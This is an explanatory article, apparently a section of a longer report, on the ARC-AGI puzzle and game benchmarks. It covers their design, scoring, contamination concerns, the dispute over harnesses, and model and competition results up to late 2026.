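The results fit the idea that agents mostly wrote down how to do particular tasks and only sometimes found lessons that applied more widely. But Zhong and colleagues ran each comparison only once, and GPT-5.6 Sol's loss on the held-out half amounts to less than one task, so it could easily be chance. The two halves were also designed to be alike, so even where the files helped, they helped only with similar tasks.

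### What a convincing result needs

A convincing result needs a comparison with a control, an otherwise identical agent without the earlier experience. In NIBench, the control was the same model with only a minimal file giving the software's location. A comparison with random play is less informative, but it still shows whether the agent learned anything that works on the new tasks. In either comparison, the test conditions have to be the same for both sides. On unseen levels of the Procgen game Miner, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 when they sampled actions from their learned probabilities, but only 0.60 when they always took the most probable action. Random play scored 1.17.

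A test of transfer also needs held-out tasks. Notes add a risk of contamination, because an agent may write down answers instead of methods. To check for this, Zhong and colleagues gave a separate model the skill files and the task instructions but no brain scans. If the model passed a task with the files but failed without them, they treated the files as leaking the answer and did not score them.

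Researchers can sometimes measure the distance between old and new tasks. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021), the first XLand paper, calculates distances between games and arranges the games on a map. The distances can be calculated because every XLand game is described in the same formal language. Without a common language, researchers can still test agents in stages, for instance on new levels, then on changed rules and then on new games, and report the stage at which earlier training stops helping.

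Finally, models should have equal budgets for adapting to a new task, but on DiG-bench they did not. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini were limited to $200 per game and GPT-5.5 to $100, while several open models had a 12-hour limit. A model that hit its limit lost the game. GPT-5.5 also had only about a quarter of its normal context window, so in some long games it could no longer see its earliest moves. Some of the differences between models may therefore reflect these limits rather than how well the models learn.

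## What did the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles show?

Each puzzle in the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks has a hidden rule and a few examples of it, usually about three and at least two. The solver then has two attempts to apply the rule to a new grid and must get every cell right. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. Language models usually receive the colours as numbers from 0 to 9.

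The invented puzzle below is simpler than the real ones because each grid has only one row. The background is 0, magenta is 6 and green is 3.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 6 6 6 0 6 0 0 | 3 3 3 0 6 0 0 |
| Example 2 | 6 0 6 6 0 0 0 | 6 0 3 3 0 0 0 |
| Example 3 | 0 6 6 0 6 6 6 | 0 6 6 0 3 3 3 |
| Test | 6 6 6 6 0 6 6 | ? |

Example 1 fits the rule that the leftmost bar turns green, but Example 2 does not. The first two examples also fit the rule that every bar longer than one cell turns green, but Example 3 does not. All three fit the rule that the longest bar turns green, which gives the answer 3 3 3 3 0 6 6. Finding this rule requires only the ideas of an object, a length and a comparison, which are part of the core knowledge that Chollet wanted such tests to assume. Every real puzzle has a different rule, so a solver has to start again each time.

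### Public and hidden puzzles

ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public puzzles for training and 120 for public evaluation, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). ARC Prize keeps another 240 hidden, split evenly between a semi-private set and a private set. It ranks commercial models on the semi-private set, which requires sending the puzzles to the companies' servers, so some of them could leak. ARC Prize uses the private set to judge its annual competition, in which programs run without internet access on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors for at most 12 hours. A program must work through both hidden sets in that time, which leaves an average of three minutes per puzzle.

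Some puzzles have more than one test grid. The 120 public evaluation puzzles have 172 test grids in total, and a solver that gets one of a puzzle's two grids right earns half the credit for that puzzle.

Most ARC-AGI-1 puzzles take one or two steps, as Vahdati and colleagues note. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but longer chains of rules, in which each step depends on the result of the one before. A harder version of the invented puzzle might turn the longest bar green, move it right by the length of the shortest bar, and recolour whatever the moved bar touches. The solver has to carry out the first two steps to find out what to recolour. In other puzzles, a small shape serves as a symbol, or the context determines which of several rules applies. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, according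 to *ARC-AGI-3*.

### Program search

The first fairly successful method was to search for a short computer program that carries out the hidden rule. The developer writes a set of simple operations, such as finding the bars, picking the longest or changing a colour. The system tries combinations of these until one turns every example input into the correct output, then runs that program on the test grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that a competitor called icecuber won the 2020 competition with a brute-force search of this kind, scoring 20% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles.

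Long chains of rules make brute-force search impractical. With 50 operations to choose from, there are 2,500 possible two-step programs but almost 16 billion six-step ones. Newer systems therefore try to search more selectively. *Combining LLMs and Genetic Search for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes first drafts of the programs and a genetic search improves them by repeatedly altering and recombining the most promising candidates.

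Program search can still solve some of the harder puzzles without a neural network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24%, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, which suggests that each solved some puzzles the other missed.

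### Test-time training

Test-time training means adjusting a model's weights using a puzzle's examples just before the model answers it. The model has usually already trained on many similar puzzles. The system turns the new puzzle's examples into practice questions. For the invented puzzle, it could hide the output of Example 3 and train the model to predict it from Examples 1 and 2, then do the same with each of the others. It can make more practice questions by flipping the grids or swapping colours, since the longest bar is still the longest in a mirror image.

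After brief training on these questions, the model predicts the output for the test grid. It may also make predictions for several flipped or recoloured versions, so that the system can choose the most frequent answer. The system then restores the original weights for the next puzzle.

The team MindsAI pioneered test-time training on ARC-AGI in 2023. It scored 33% on the private puzzles at the end of that year and 55.5% in the 2024 competition. MindsAI did not publish its method, and the ARChitects won the 2024 prize with 53.5%. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) reports 47.5% on the semi-private puzzles. It also compares a neural model that predicts output grids directly with a system that writes programs. Without test-time training, the neural model solved 42.2% of the puzzles that the program-writing system solved, while a similar model with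 test-time training solved 73.5% of them.

CompressARC takes the method to an extreme. As *ARC Prize 2025* describes, it trains a tiny network from scratch on each puzzle alone, for about 20 minutes on one consumer graphics card. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles and 4% of those in ARC-AGI-2. Each network learned only from the puzzle it was trying to solve, although its design also builds in some assumptions about grids.

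### Refinement loops

OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, meaning it works through a problem in a long text before it answers. In December 2024, a preview version scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, a figure cited in *Watson & Holmes* (2026). In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored only 3% on ARC-AGI-2. The preview differed from the released model, so the harder puzzles may not explain the whole drop.

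Much of the progress later in 2025 came from refinement loops, in which a system repeatedly tests and improves a proposed solution. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes one built by the company Poetiq. A language model writes a program to solve the puzzle, and the system runs and checks it. If the program is wrong, the model revises it and the system checks it again. The system combines several independent runs to make the final answer more reliable.

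In the invented puzzle, the first program might turn every bar longer than one cell green. This works for Examples 1 and 2 but recolours both bars in Example 3. The mismatch shows the model what to fix, and a second program that turns only the longest bar green passes all three. The loop depends on having examples with known answers. Passing them doesn't guarantee that the rule is right, since a program that stored the three outputs would pass too.

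Poetiq's loop raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, but it also raised the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31. At the time, the best commercial model without such a loop was Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). Poetiq acknowledged this solver was specialised for ARC-AGI but said the larger system behind it was designed for general use.

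Other loops refine instructions written in ordinary language, or build a library of program parts that helped solve earlier puzzles. Reasoning models also check and correct their work as they reason, sometimes more than they need to. Gemini 3 Pro solved one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle with 96 tokens (short pieces of text) of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, used 138,000.

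### From 3% to over 90%

The winners of the 2025 competition, two NVIDIA researchers who called themselves NVARC, scored 24.03% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Their model had 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, and cost about $0.20 per puzzle to run. They combined test-time training with many computer-generated practice puzzles.

A year later, Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, and four teams passed the competition's 85% target (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). These systems also ran offline on limited hardware, so the gain over 2025 did not come from using larger computers during the test. Better open models and better ways of using them probably both contributed. Frieder, whose entry scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard, attributes the result to many complementary choices. Several agents wrote and tested programs separately, and a refiner inspected their solutions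 and revised the answers. Frieder fit a model with 176 billion parameters on four graphics processors by removing some of its parts and storing many of the remaining weights at very low precision.

Commercial models improved just as quickly. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% on 17 November. The table compares the two versions of the benchmark. Its figures for the two loops by Berman and Pang come from *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026).

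| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 2025 | 20% | 4% |
| Berman's refinement loop with Grok-4 | 2025 | 79.6% | 29.4% |
| Pang's refinement loop | 2025 | 77.1% | 26.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 96% | 84.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 97.5% | 92.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 98.5% | 95.8% |

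In February 2026, Vahdati and colleagues found that every type of method scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. They took this as a sign of fundamental limits in the methods' ability to combine rules. By November, the gap had almost disappeared for the strongest models, so any such limits were not fundamental to language models. The gap remains for weaker models such as Reflection's Beam 1.0, released in October 2026, which scored 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2.

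ARC-AGI-1 can no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Ten entries from between June and November 2026 on ARC Prize's page have the same score, 98.5%. ARC-AGI-2 is close to that point, although it still distinguishes smaller models well.

The cost of good results also fell. Vahdati and colleagues put the cost per ARC-AGI-1 puzzle at $4,500 for o3 and, a year later, about $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 90.5%. They think the cost fell largely because the systems ran fewer attempts in parallel. They estimate that even the most efficient leading systems at the start of 2026 still cost 20 to 40 times as much as human effort.

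### How much of the gain came from practice?

*ARC Prize 2025* argues that the ARC-AGI puzzles, which were meant to be impossible to prepare for, no longer fully meet that aim. If the hidden puzzles are similar enough to the public ones, a model trained on a lot of public material may need much less adaptation to solve them, even if it has never seen them. ARC Prize believes this is happening with both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or by design.

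Its main evidence is a passage from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC Prize had sent the model only grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or any colours, yet the model used the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to 3 and 6.

This is strong evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material before. If it had guessed at random from the ten colours, it would have had a 1 in 90 chance of matching both numbers. But it is weak evidence about how much the exposure helped. Public ARC puzzles and discussions of them have been online since 2019, so a model could easily pick up the colour code without seeing any hidden puzzle. Knowing that 6 is magenta also doesn't help a model work out a puzzle's rule, such as that the longest bar turns green. ARC Prize accepts that it cannot measure the size of the effect, and says that reasoning models have made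 genuine progress.

Solving hidden puzzles still requires a form of adaptation. Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% in an offline test on puzzles that *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes as concealed. Unless those puzzles leaked, the system could not have memorised the answers and had to work out each puzzle's rule from the examples.

Practice can help a system solve puzzles it hasn't seen, just as someone who has done thousands of crosswords will find the next one easier, although all the clues are new. High scores on hidden puzzles show that a system can handle new rules in a familiar format, which is near transfer, but not how well it would have done without the practice. NVARC needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24%, according to Vahdati and colleagues, while people in ARC Prize's study solved ARC-AGI-2 puzzles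 without any such training.

CompressARC's 4% on ARC-AGI-2 gives some idea of what a system can do without practice, but CompressARC is far too small to stand in for a leading language model. A proper control would be a leading model retrained without any ARC-like puzzles. A cheaper test would be to rewrite the puzzles with unfamiliar symbols or in a different layout and see whether the model's scores fall. A large drop would mean that the scores depend heavily on familiarity with the format. A small drop would still not show how much the model had learned about the kinds of rule that puzzle designers tend to use.

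### Does a correct grid mean the right rule?

A solver can produce the right grid with the wrong rule. If the invented puzzle had only its first two examples, a model could infer that every bar longer than one cell turns green. On a test grid with one long bar and one single cell, it would still get full marks.

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has studied this problem with ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around basic concepts such as inside and outside. The researchers had models state the rule in words as well as draw the output grid. As Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) summarise in *PotARCin*, models could produce correct grids by relying on unintended shortcuts. Models also sometimes found a plausible rule but failed to carry it out. Grid scores can therefore overstate or understate how often a model has found the intended idea.

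PotARCin, from September 2026, tests whether a model can use a rule in other ways. Besides the usual task of producing the output grid, there are five tests for each puzzle. For the invented puzzle, a model would have to:

- write a program that turns the longest bar green in any similar grid
- judge which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule, with no mistakes
- make up a new pair that follows it
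- repair a faulty pair without changing too much of it
- work backwards from an output, for example from 3 3 0 6 to 6 6 0 6

Programs mark all the answers. The researchers tested five models on the 400 public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and on 50 new puzzles of their own, which they judged between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. The table shows how often each model produced the correct grid and how often it passed all five additional tests.

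| Model | ARC-AGI-1: grid | ARC-AGI-1: all five | New puzzles: grid | New puzzles: all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1% | 58.2% | 45% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 37.6% | 64% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2% | 46.6% | 31% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9% | 20.6% | 24% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4% | 38.6% | 17% | 2% |

Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passed each test 80% of the time would pass all five only 33% of the time if its failures were unrelated. The models did better than this kind of calculation predicts. GPT-5.4 passed all five tests on 46.6% of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, compared with the 34.0% expected if its results had been independent.

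Beger and colleagues checked whether different tests reveal more failures than repeating one test, using 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when it took five different tests once each, and in 20.2% when it took one test five times. Without the test of making up a new pair, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. On this evidence, many of the failures came from general unreliability, and it is uncertain how many came from a rule that the model could use in only one way.

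The usual ARC-AGI score would have missed some differences between the models. Gemini and Claude were almost equal at producing the correct grid, but Gemini passed all five tests on far more of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Kimi was the worst of the five models at producing correct grids, but scored nearly twice as high as MiniMax on the full set of tests.

Models also made mistakes on puzzles after writing a program that solved the examples and test grid. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, they misjudged 7% of the pairs shown to them, got 16% of the pairs they made up wrong, and failed 10% of the time when working backwards. Beger and colleagues describe this as contradicting a rule that the model had formulated correctly. However, each test was in a new conversation, so the model could not consult its program and had to work out the rule again. A person returning to a puzzle they had solved some time ago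 might also make a mistake.

The models may have scored low on the new puzzles partly because the puzzles were unfamiliar. The ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles are public, and at least one of the five models had reportedly trained on them. But the new puzzles were probably also harder. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 64% of them, not far below the 68.8% that Vahdati and colleagues report for it on ARC-AGI-2. PotARCin allowed one attempt instead of two and generally used low reasoning settings, so the small difference is not evidence that Claude depended on familiar puzzles.

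Claude's score for passing all five tests on ARC-AGI-1 fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when the researchers turned off its reasoning. Models released since the study, or the same models with more time to reason, might do considerably better.

The study also has no human baseline for the five tests. Two or three members of the research team tried each new puzzle, and the team kept it if at least one of them produced the correct grid. Many people who understand a rule such as "the longest bar turns green" could not write a program that applies it, so they would fail the first test.

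## What did the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 show?

Puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 give the solver all the evidence at the start, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player has to collect it by acting. In the public game cd82, for example, the player copies a target picture in the top left corner by turning a bucket to face the right way and dipping it in paint. New players see only coloured cells, and have to find out what each key does and that the goal is to copy the picture.

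### How the games work

The screen is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can use up to five keys, an undo command and clicks on individual cells. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal, and planning and carrying out the moves. The earlier puzzles mostly required model-building.

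Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine earlier rules with new ones, so a player who passes a level without understanding it will probably get stuck soon after. The games contain no letters, numbers, pictures of familiar things such as flowers, or conventions such as green for "go".

### Keeping the games unfamiliar

To make practice less useful than it was for the earlier puzzles, ARC Prize published only 25 of the 135 games and designed the hidden ones to differ from them and share few of their rules. It tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and reserves the other 55 for its annual competition. A model could still learn the general format from the public games.

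The designers also check that the games differ from each other. For each pair of games, they compare the length of a single program that solves both with the combined length of two programs that each solve one. If the single program is no more than half as long, the games are probably too similar. This is a practical version of Chollet's idea that two tasks are close when their solutions have a lot in common, but it is lenient. If each separate program has 1,000 lines, a joint program of 1,200 lines would pass, even though the second game adds only 200 lines to the first.

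Other checks prevent players from winning by luck. Software plays each game at random for up to a million moves and must not win any level after the tutorial. ARC Prize also maps the states a game can reach and estimates the chance that random play would win a level, which must be no higher than 1 in 10,000. It allows a higher chance on tutorial levels, such as 1 in 355 on the first level of the public game ls20.

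Luck had been a concern in a trial version with six games in summer 2025. The two best entries searched through possible actions for a combination that happened to win. The winner, from the company Tufa Labs, used a small neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, and scored 12.58% on the three hidden games.

### How ARC Prize calculates the score

For each level that an AI system completes, ARC Prize compares its number of actions with the human baseline, the median among first-time players who completed that level:

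level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

A system that matches the baseline gets 100% for the level. One that takes twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. An unfinished level scores zero.

Later levels count for more because they require a better understanding of the game. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. In a game with five levels, the weights add up to 15. A system that completes only the first four levels, taking as many actions as people do on each, scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 15, or 66.7%. If it takes twice as many actions on each of those levels, it scores a quarter of that, 16.7%.

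| Result in a five-level game | Game score |
|---|---|
| All five levels at the human pace | 100% |
| First four levels at the human pace | 66.7% |
| All five levels with twice the actions | 25% |
| First four levels with twice the actions | 16.7% |
| Level 1 only, at the human pace | 6.7% |

The final score is the average over all games. A system gets some extra credit for beating the human baseline on a level, but its score for a game cannot exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. Completing four levels out of five therefore earns at most 66.7%, however fast the system plays.

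The technical paper is inconsistent about the size of this extra credit. Its text gives a maximum of 115% for a level, but its formula caps the ratio of human to AI actions at 1.15 and then squares it, which gives 132%. A system that completes the first four levels in half the human number of actions and the fifth in twice the human number would score 85.0% for the game with the 115% maximum and 96.5% by the formula. The 115% maximum is probably the one in use, because ARC Prize gives that figure in its scoring guide. *VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for these games, describes the rule the same way, and Zeng and colleagues apply the cap after squaring. The difference disappears when a system uses no more actions than people on every level it completes.

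Only moves in the game count as actions, so a system can reason for any length of time or run any amount of code without lowering its score. The number of actions is a simple stand-in for the experience in Chollet's formula. This count leaves out computing power, which ARC Prize reports separately as cost.

To limit that cost, ARC Prize stops a system once it has used five times the human baseline on a level. The paper calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed that slowly would earn at most 4% of its full score. This is true for that level, but the system also can't play the later ones. In a five-level game, a system stopped on level 2 loses the 80% of the game's score that depends on levels 3 to 5.

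### How the first models failed

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. In a six-level game, completing only the tutorial at the human pace earns a score of 4.8% on that game. A model that did this in one game out of ten and completed nothing in the others would average about 0.5%.

These models played in ARC Prize's minimal set-up, now called the Standard harness. Every model gets the same short prompt, which tells it that it is playing a game and should try to win. The model has no tools, but it can leave notes for itself in its replies.

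ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by two slightly later models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared the models' reasoning with a written strategy for each game, and people checked the findings.

The most common mistake was to identify what an action did without working out its purpose in the game. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth move that one key turned the bucket, and by its sixth it had observed another key dip the bucket in paint. It never combined the two actions to copy the target picture, and scored 0%.

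The models also mistook unfamiliar games for ones in their training data. A superficial resemblance led GPT-5.5 to treat ls20, a game about key combinations, as the arcade game Breakout. Its prior knowledge was a handicap here, because it adopted Breakout's rules and wasted moves testing ideas from that game.

Winning a level could reinforce a model's misunderstanding of the game. In ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions even though it misinterpreted a click as teleporting its character. The level was easy enough that this mistake didn't matter. The second level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to fill them and never recovered.

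ARC Prize found that the two models tended to fail differently. Opus quickly settled on a theory and stuck to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to come up with the right idea but less likely to act on it. In the game ar25, it identified that movements were mirrored, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

Some of this indecision may have come from the harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.5 may have kept reopening questions because it no longer had access to the reasoning it had used to answer them.

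### From 0.5% to 100%

Scores then rose quickly. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, both in the official set-up. In September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with a new harness called the Provider Adapter. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% with the adapter. It scored 70.3% with the Standard harness, according to Faisal.

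| Model | Date | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

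The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results page, which does not name the harness. The figure is almost certainly an adapter score, since Faisal gives the model's Standard score as 81.2%.

The rise from 30.2% in July to 99.9% in September involved both a better model and a different harness. With the Standard harness alone, the best score roughly doubled. The new harness can't explain the rest by itself, because OpenAI had tried similar settings with GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored only 38.3% on the easier public games. GPT-6 Astra was much better than its predecessor in either set-up.

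Most smaller models still trail the leading ones on ARC-AGI-3. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, from November, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. The two benchmarks evidently require somewhat different abilities, and ARC-AGI-3 can still distinguish between models below the top.

### What GPT-6 Astra did differently

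GPT-6 Astra wrote down its discoveries in a shorthand it made up for each game, whereas earlier models lost track of theirs. One plan in the game s5i5 reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to the parts with colours 8 and 10. Other notes recorded the position of every control, the direction the player was facing, or the rules discovered so far. ARC Prize had seen other models keep such notes, but found Astra's unusually precise and compact.

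With the Provider Adapter, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do or better. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems learned to complete the games.

The size of this lead partly reflects the incentives. ARC Prize paid people for each game they finished, so it often made more sense for them to try something quickly than to think longer to save one move. A model loses no points by thinking between moves, but the thinking is expensive. Astra's 62.7% run cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 semi-private games, compared with about $13 per game for people before bonuses.

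ARC Prize also varied how much Astra reasoned before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter, but it mattered a lot with the Standard harness, where low reasoning effort was worse than none. This may be because a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible reply, which it can carry forward, while a model with a little private reasoning loses that reasoning after each move.

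Besides preserving private reasoning, the adapter probably helped by keeping more of the earlier conversation available, in full or in summary. Performance rose from 35.2% to 96.7% even at the lowest setting, where reasoning effort was set to none and there should have been little private reasoning to preserve.

### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize originally allowed no special harness on its official leaderboard, because a person who writes a good strategy into the harness has done part of the model's work. To illustrate this, it released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

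A team at Duke University built a harness that let Claude Opus 4.6 run Python code to search and reorganise its record of a game. In early tests, the harness raised Opus's score on a variant of the game TR87 from 0% to 97.1%, but Opus scored 0% on BP35 both with and without it. ARC Prize concluded that models could see the games well enough, and that success with a custom harness on familiar games did not carry over to new ones.

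The second conclusion is better supported than the first, though two games are not much evidence for either. Opus's success on TR87 doesn't rule out a problem with vision, because code that processes the grid may help a model that has trouble reading it. Battleday and colleagues rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as short strings of text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every level of all five. This fits the idea that reading the grids was part of the difficulty. But the text versions could not reproduce all the spatial logic of the originals, so they may also have been easier in other ways.

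OpenAI objected that even the minimal set-up was a harness and suited its models badly. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately before each action and to keep that reasoning for later. In ARC Prize's set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol had access to its past moves and brief notes about them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn.

The harness also removed the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 pictures. People need around 50 actions to finish the sixth level of the game vc33, so by the end of a level that long, a model would no longer be able to see the first pictures.

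When OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the same games. By that estimate, the model was still behind the average tester, but by much less than its official score suggested.

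The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%. The comparison is unfair to Opus 5 because the 38.3% comes from the public games, while official scores come from the semi-private ones. With the same set-up for both, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and only 7.8% on the semi-private games.

The Decoder also reported that Chollet, in reply, still ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a company offers to all its customers. He admitted that using different settings for different companies might make comparisons less equal, but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has published results for both harnesses since September.

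### What does each set-up measure?

The Standard harness measures how well a model plays when it has to write down everything it will need later. This requirement is the same for every model, but it affects some more than others. Switching to the Provider Adapter adds about 48 points to Gemini 4 Argon's score, 30 to GPT-6.2 Astra's and 17 to Claude Fable 5.2's. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra takes the lead from Fable 5.2, which scores highest with the Standard harness. A difference between two Standard scores may therefore reflect how well each model takes notes as much as how well it learns.

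ARC Prize still thinks that an artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently, should manage without the adapter. This seems too strict a condition for matching people. The human participants remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier and did not have to rely on written notes. The Provider Adapter puts a model in a more similar position without adding tools that the participants lacked. It is therefore better for comparing models with people, while the Standard harness has the advantage of giving every company's model the same interface.

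A score from a custom harness reflects both the model and the ideas of the harness's designers. In July, *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reported 85.1% on the public games for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that scored 13.3% in the official set-up. The harness let the model write reusable code and store what it learned, but the budget was also different. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where developers report their own scores, lists three other systems from that month at 99.0%, 99.9% and 100%. One of them, Retrodict, makes a model check each theory against everything that has happened so far before it takes another action.

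These scores were far above the official record at the time, but all of them came from public games that the harness designers could study. They show how much good tools and a good method can help a model, but are weak evidence of how it would handle a game that was new to the designers too. The method may still be general. The technical paper predicted that the best ideas from harnesses would become part of the models, as had happened with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's notes may be an example, since it built symbolic models of the games without a harness telling it to.

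### The 2026 competition

Commercial models could not enter the ARC-AGI-3 track of ARC Prize's annual competition, which runs offline like the ARC-AGI-2 track. Winners also had to publish their code. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, and Yi-Chia Chen, the winner on ARC-AGI-2, came second.

Frieder's entry scored 75.56% on the track's public leaderboard, using an open model on one graphics card for up to nine hours. The agents tested ideas about the rules by trying a few actions at a time. They then recorded in files the rules they had confirmed, the ideas they had ruled out and the scripts that might be useful again. The files remained available when the model's context filled up, and the model's weights did not change in response to the test games.

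These scores are close to what the best commercial models achieved with the Standard harness, but the entrants built their systems for this benchmark. The scores still show that playing such games well no longer requires a leading company's model. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers $700,000 for the first eligible system to score 100%. Nobody claimed the prize in 2026, so it will carry over to the next competition.

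Alexis Fox and colleagues won the first prize for a paper. They let a model use code to search a complete record of its observations and actions. Fox had also worked on the Duke harness that ARC Prize used as a warning in March. The award is consistent with ARC Prize's policy, which always treated such research as useful in practice but kept its scores separate.

### A milestone, but not proof of AGI

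The technical paper said in advance that a system would beat the benchmark if it matched human efficiency, on average, across the private games on first contact. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra did this on the semi-private half. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but does not consider the model an AGI. It had already said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after the result.

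In March, the technical paper also argued that AI reasoning is tied to fields in which a model has a lot of knowledge and can get exact feedback on its answers. Astra's success in games without instructions counts against a strong version of this view, unless Astra trained on many similar games. Such training is feasible, because software can generate imitations and each completed level is a clear signal of success, but outsiders can't see the training data to check.

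ARC Prize itself points out that the games are much simpler than the real world. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Each game also has fixed rules and a definite goal. The player has to discover the goal, but a designer has already chosen it and made sure people can reach it.

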